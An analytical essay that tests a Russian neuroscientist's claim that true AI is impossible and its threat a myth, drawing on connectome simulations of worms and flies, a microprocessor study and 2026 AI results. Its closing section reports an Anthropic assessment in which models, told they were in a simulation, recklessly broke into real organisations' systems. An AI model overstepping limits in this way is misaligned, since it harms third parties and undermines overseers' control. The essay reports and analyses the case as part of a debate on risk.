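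If Aru is right, a machine could still do any task a person can, without experiencing anything. That would make true AI impossible only if thinking "as a human does" has to include experience. Savelyev could define it that way, but his passage on AI doesn't mention consciousness.

### Can the brain do something that no computer can calculate?

A computer could not reach human-level ability if no calculation could reproduce some of the things people do. A lack of hormones or consciousness would not stop it from reaching that level.

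The best-known argument for this limit comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who bases it on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. For any consistent set of mechanical rules that covers basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules can't prove. Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so cannot be following such rules. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent. People have no guarantee that their own reasoning is consistent, and it often contains contradictions.

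Other authors look for the limit in physics. *The robot and the human. Where's their similarity limit?* (2018), an article in a Russian physics journal, presents the brain as processing information at all levels, from the quantum to the social. But an ordinary computer can calculate how a quantum system behaves, although the calculation may take too much time and memory to be practical. To rule out imitation by computer in principle, someone would have to identify a brain process that no program can approximate closely enough and show that thinking depends on it.

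In *On the Difference between Artificial and Natural Intelligence* (2020), the Russian physicist V. A. Namiot asked whether a system that follows algorithms could model natural intelligence even in principle. He wrote that a mathematically rigorous answer was not yet possible. Savelyev's conclusion could still be right, but Namiot's view doesn't support it.

Savelyev doesn't argue for such a limit where he discusses AI in *The Poverty of the Brain*. He comes closest in his remark about the primitive computer, but there he contrasts fast search with the slow growth of connections, and growth is a physical process that a program can simulate. The rest of his account is about blood flow, cell chemistry and electrical signals. He gives good reasons to think these are difficult to reproduce, but he identifies nothing in them that a computer could not calculate.

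## Must we understand the brain before a machine can think or do harm?

Even if a computer could calculate everything a brain does, engineers would still have to know what to calculate. The fourth premise is that they don't know, because nobody knows how thinking arises from brain structure.

For human thought, this is correct. Neuroscientists know a good deal about what particular regions and circuits do, but no theory lets them work out from a map of a brain what its owner can think. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to model whole brains on computers, calls the step from structure to function an unsolved challenge. It adds that nobody knows which biological details a faithful model needs. Its list of candidates includes glial cells and hormones, both of which Savelyev complains that engineers ignore.

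### Forty years with the map of a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work in which they traced neurons by hand through printed microscope images.

Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* lists simulation projects going back to about 1997. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, has produced basic crawling, but its worm cannot yet learn or navigate by smell and temperature. A Chinese model from 2024, BAAIWorm, links simulated neurons to a body with 96 muscles and zigzags towards a chemical source. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons and, unlike real worms, doesn't learn.

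The wiring map alone isn't enough to simulate the worm, because it shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds to its inputs. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few. Worm neurons also release neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can affect cells with no synapse between them. One group switched on neurons with light, followed the signals between 23,433 pairs of cells, and found that the signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

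The evidence from the worm therefore supports Savelyev's case against expecting a wiring diagram to explain a mind. But much of what modellers lack is data, which they could collect without a theory of thought. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of the worm's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so progress may be slow partly because so few people are working on it.

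### A fully mapped chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) examined what the methods of neuroscience would reveal if the data were complete. They applied these methods to a processor with 3,510 transistors from an early games console. They had a map of every connection and could read the voltage on every wire. Engineers already understand how this chip works, so they could compare their results with the right answer.

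They treated three games as the chip's behaviours. In one experiment they imitated brain-injury studies, in which researchers look for the abilities an animal loses when part of its brain is damaged. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 was needed for only one or two of the games. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that a particular game happens to need, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the chip contains special transistors for Donkey Kong.

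Grouping the transistors by their wiring revealed real patterns, but fell far short of explaining how the chip reads and carries out instructions. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because it suggests that neuroscientists might not be able to understand the brain with their present methods, even if they had perfect data.

Jonas and Kording's chip study is poor evidence that nobody can build what they don't understand. They ran three games on a simulated copy of the chip, made from a map of its wiring. To make such a copy, a programmer has to know how the transistors are connected and how each responds to its inputs, but not what the circuits are for. Copying a brain this way would be much harder. Jonas and Kording point out that neurons are vastly more complex than transistors and partly random, and that nobody can yet reconstruct how each one responds.

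### What fly models predict

Models of the fruit fly show how far researchers can get with little more than a map of the brain's connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons from a fly's brain. Every neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up incoming signals, slowly losing charge, and firing when it reached a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of the connection, and the chemical that the first neuron was predicted to release determined whether it excited or inhibited the second. The group had only one number to adjust, the effect of a single synapse.

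They then activated the neurons that detect sugar and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. It fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in one run out of a hundred.

Of the 164 predictions the researchers could check against experiments, 91% were right. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy because it includes a test of 106 cell types, of which only 14 made real flies extend the feeding tube. Guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87% on that test. The model scored 95% on it and 84% on everything else. More impressively, the model predicted that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies to salt would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this. Its errors involved neurons that inhibit others or appear to rely on neuropeptides, neither of which it represents well.

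In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled the fly's motion vision with 45,669 neurons. They fixed the model's wiring to match the connectome, then estimated 734 unknown properties of the cells and synapses by training it to detect motion in video clips, without using recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 such models, whose typical prediction of whether a cell type prefers brightening or darkening was right for all 32 types with a known preference.

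The models made different predictions for some other cells. One type responds to upward motion in living flies. Some models predicted this, some predicted a response to downward motion, and others predicted no preferred direction, even though all of them had the same wiring and were trained on the same task. The models that predicted the correct direction had the lowest average error, but it was less than half a percent lower than that of the models that predicted the opposite direction. So even a researcher who knows both the wiring and the task may not be able to tell how a circuit works.

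### The "uploaded" fly

In early 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is now head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual body. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington responded by posting a paper on a model her team had started building before the announcement. They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination to walk. If a worm's wiring can make a fly walk after enough training, a walking fly is not evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that Eon's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

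More demonstrations followed in September, after the release of a new map of a male fly's nervous system. In one, a virtual fly played the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that the fly's maker had trained it on one track, and that it could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

Brunton's criticism doesn't apply to an untrained model from October 2026. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from one fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. They kept the settings of Shiu's model and placed the network in a virtual body. Fixed rules translated smells into the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of motor neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies searched for 32 sources of smell hidden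 behind walls in nine arenas.

They reached 95% of the sources. When the group kept each neuron's number of connections but changed its partners, the figure fell to 18%. When it replayed a fly's leg commands with the senses switched off, the figure was 2%. The behaviour therefore depended on the real wiring and on feedback from the senses.

The same model also shows gaps in the map. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose roles in the living fly are known, and only seven fully met their preset criteria. The escape command reached the neuron that triggers the jump only after they added an electrical connection by hand. A smell activated 68% of the model's Kenyon cells, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, until they weakened one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

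The fly models show that "nobody knows how behaviour arises from brain structure" is no longer true of every brain, but this does not extend to human thought. Mineault notes that wiring determines more of what a fly's brain does, whereas in the mammalian cortex much depends on learning. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped synapse by synapse is about a cubic millimetre, and they have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

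### Can Savelyev read talent from a brain he can't explain?

The fourth premise is hard to reconcile with cerebral sorting, which requires Savelyev to know which brain structures go with which abilities. If nobody knows how thinking arises from structure, it is unclear how he would interpret a brain scan.

Savelyev's best reply is that prediction doesn't require explanation. Doctors knew that smokers were more likely to get lung cancer long before they knew how smoke damages cells. In the same way, he could find that a certain brain area tends to be large in musicians, and use this to spot musical talent without knowing how the area works.

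That reply is consistent, but he doesn't have the data to support it. He would need measurements of both ability and brain cell structure in many people, and he himself complains that nobody has compared scans of living people with the cell structure of the same brains after death. The fly results also suggest that coarse anatomy may not be enough. Lappalainen and colleagues' models predicted neural activity poorly when they included only which types of cell connect, and the size of a cortical area is a much cruder measure. It might still predict a broad talent, but Savelyev would have to show that it does.

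The reply also weakens Savelyev's argument, because if he can get reliable results from patterns in data without a theory of thought, he can't object in principle when AI builders do the same.

### Training without a theory

Engineers build a language model by training a network to predict how passages of text continue, not by working from an account of how people think. After a vast number of small adjustments to its weights, the network can write grammatical sentences, although nobody has given it the rules of grammar. Engineers then give it problems and adjust the weights again to make successful attempts more likely.

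Thinking brains also evolved without anyone understanding them. Savelyev could object that evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and that language models take a shortcut by learning from text that human brains produced. Both points are true, and the second is a good reason not to credit the models with working everything out for themselves. But learning from human text explains where their abilities come from, and is no reason to think they lack them.

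Training does require a way to tell success from failure. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and a forecast turns out right or wrong. But Zanichelli and colleagues write that brain-like AI lacks standard criteria for judging whether a model matches a brain. They distinguish a simulation, which produces the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one.

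The fourth premise is therefore a serious obstacle to brain-like AI, but AI companies mostly aren't trying to build it. Kugaevskikh told RT in September that research on AI that copies the brain has found little practical use, and that projects to digitise a fly may reveal more about brains than about AI.

### What AI could do by the end of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the community that maintains the language certified it the next day.

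This proof is hard to reconcile with Savelyev's remark that a "primitive computer" only runs through solutions it already has, because nobody had this solution before. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

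A mathematical proof might be a special case because mathematics is so orderly, but AI models have also improved on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard one. The result therefore depends partly on the software around the model, and the lower score is fairer to compare with other models' results.

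AI systems have also caught up with people at predicting real events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson of the forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

These results show human-level ability at several demanding tasks, and in mathematics they go beyond what any person had managed alone. They don't show human-level ability at every task, particularly where success is hard to score, or show whether the systems work like a brain. Savelyev could accept all of these results and still say that no machine thinks as a human does, but that would be a claim about how machines work rather than what they can do.

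### Is the threat a myth?

The last step of the argument, from "true AI is impossible" to "the threat is a myth", works only if a machine must think like a person to be dangerous. This is false, because the danger depends on what a system does and what it has access to. Even simple software can do harm. In 2017 WannaCry, a malicious program with no intelligence, spread from computer to computer and disrupted hospitals across England.

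AI models have already caused incidents of this kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

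Savelyev could reply that these were accidents with a tool, and that the myth is the machine that escapes human control. Kugaevskikh takes roughly this view. He told RT on 1 December 2026 that fears of losing control are unfounded, because AI solves the problems people give it and doesn't set its own goals, even when it improves itself. He suspects that developers who call for a slowdown want to shut out their competitors. That may be true of some, but the danger they warn about could still be real.

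His point about goals is stronger, but the models in Anthropic's tests didn't need goals of their own to do damage. People had given them a task, and they pursued it where they should not have. Kugaevskikh seems to recognise this pattern. In a September RT headline, he describes AI as working on the principle "I see the goal, I don't see the obstacles". He also accepts that AI can threaten information security. When RT asked about Anthropic's report of a theoretical break of two common security standards, he replied that cryptography appeared to be at risk, though he wanted to see the details.

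Mikhail Piradov, a neurologist and vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, is far more pessimistic. According to the Moskva news agency, he said at a press conference that AI will lead to the end of humanity if it escapes society's control, because algorithms that think faster than people will not need them. But thinking faster than people doesn't by itself give a machine a motive or the means to destroy them, and in the reported remarks he doesn't explain how it would get either.

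Piradov and Savelyev have both spent their careers on the brain, yet they disagree about whether AI is dangerous, so expertise in that field evidently doesn't settle the question. Kugaevskikh agrees with Savelyev that neural networks are unlike brains, but he dismisses the fear of AI because the networks lack goals, which is a separate claim.

The fourth premise can even count against the last step. Engineers can inspect every weight in a neural network, just as Jonas and Kording could inspect every wire in the chip they studied, but they often can't explain why the network gives a particular answer. If people can't work out from a system's structure what it will do, they have less reason to be confident that it is harmless.
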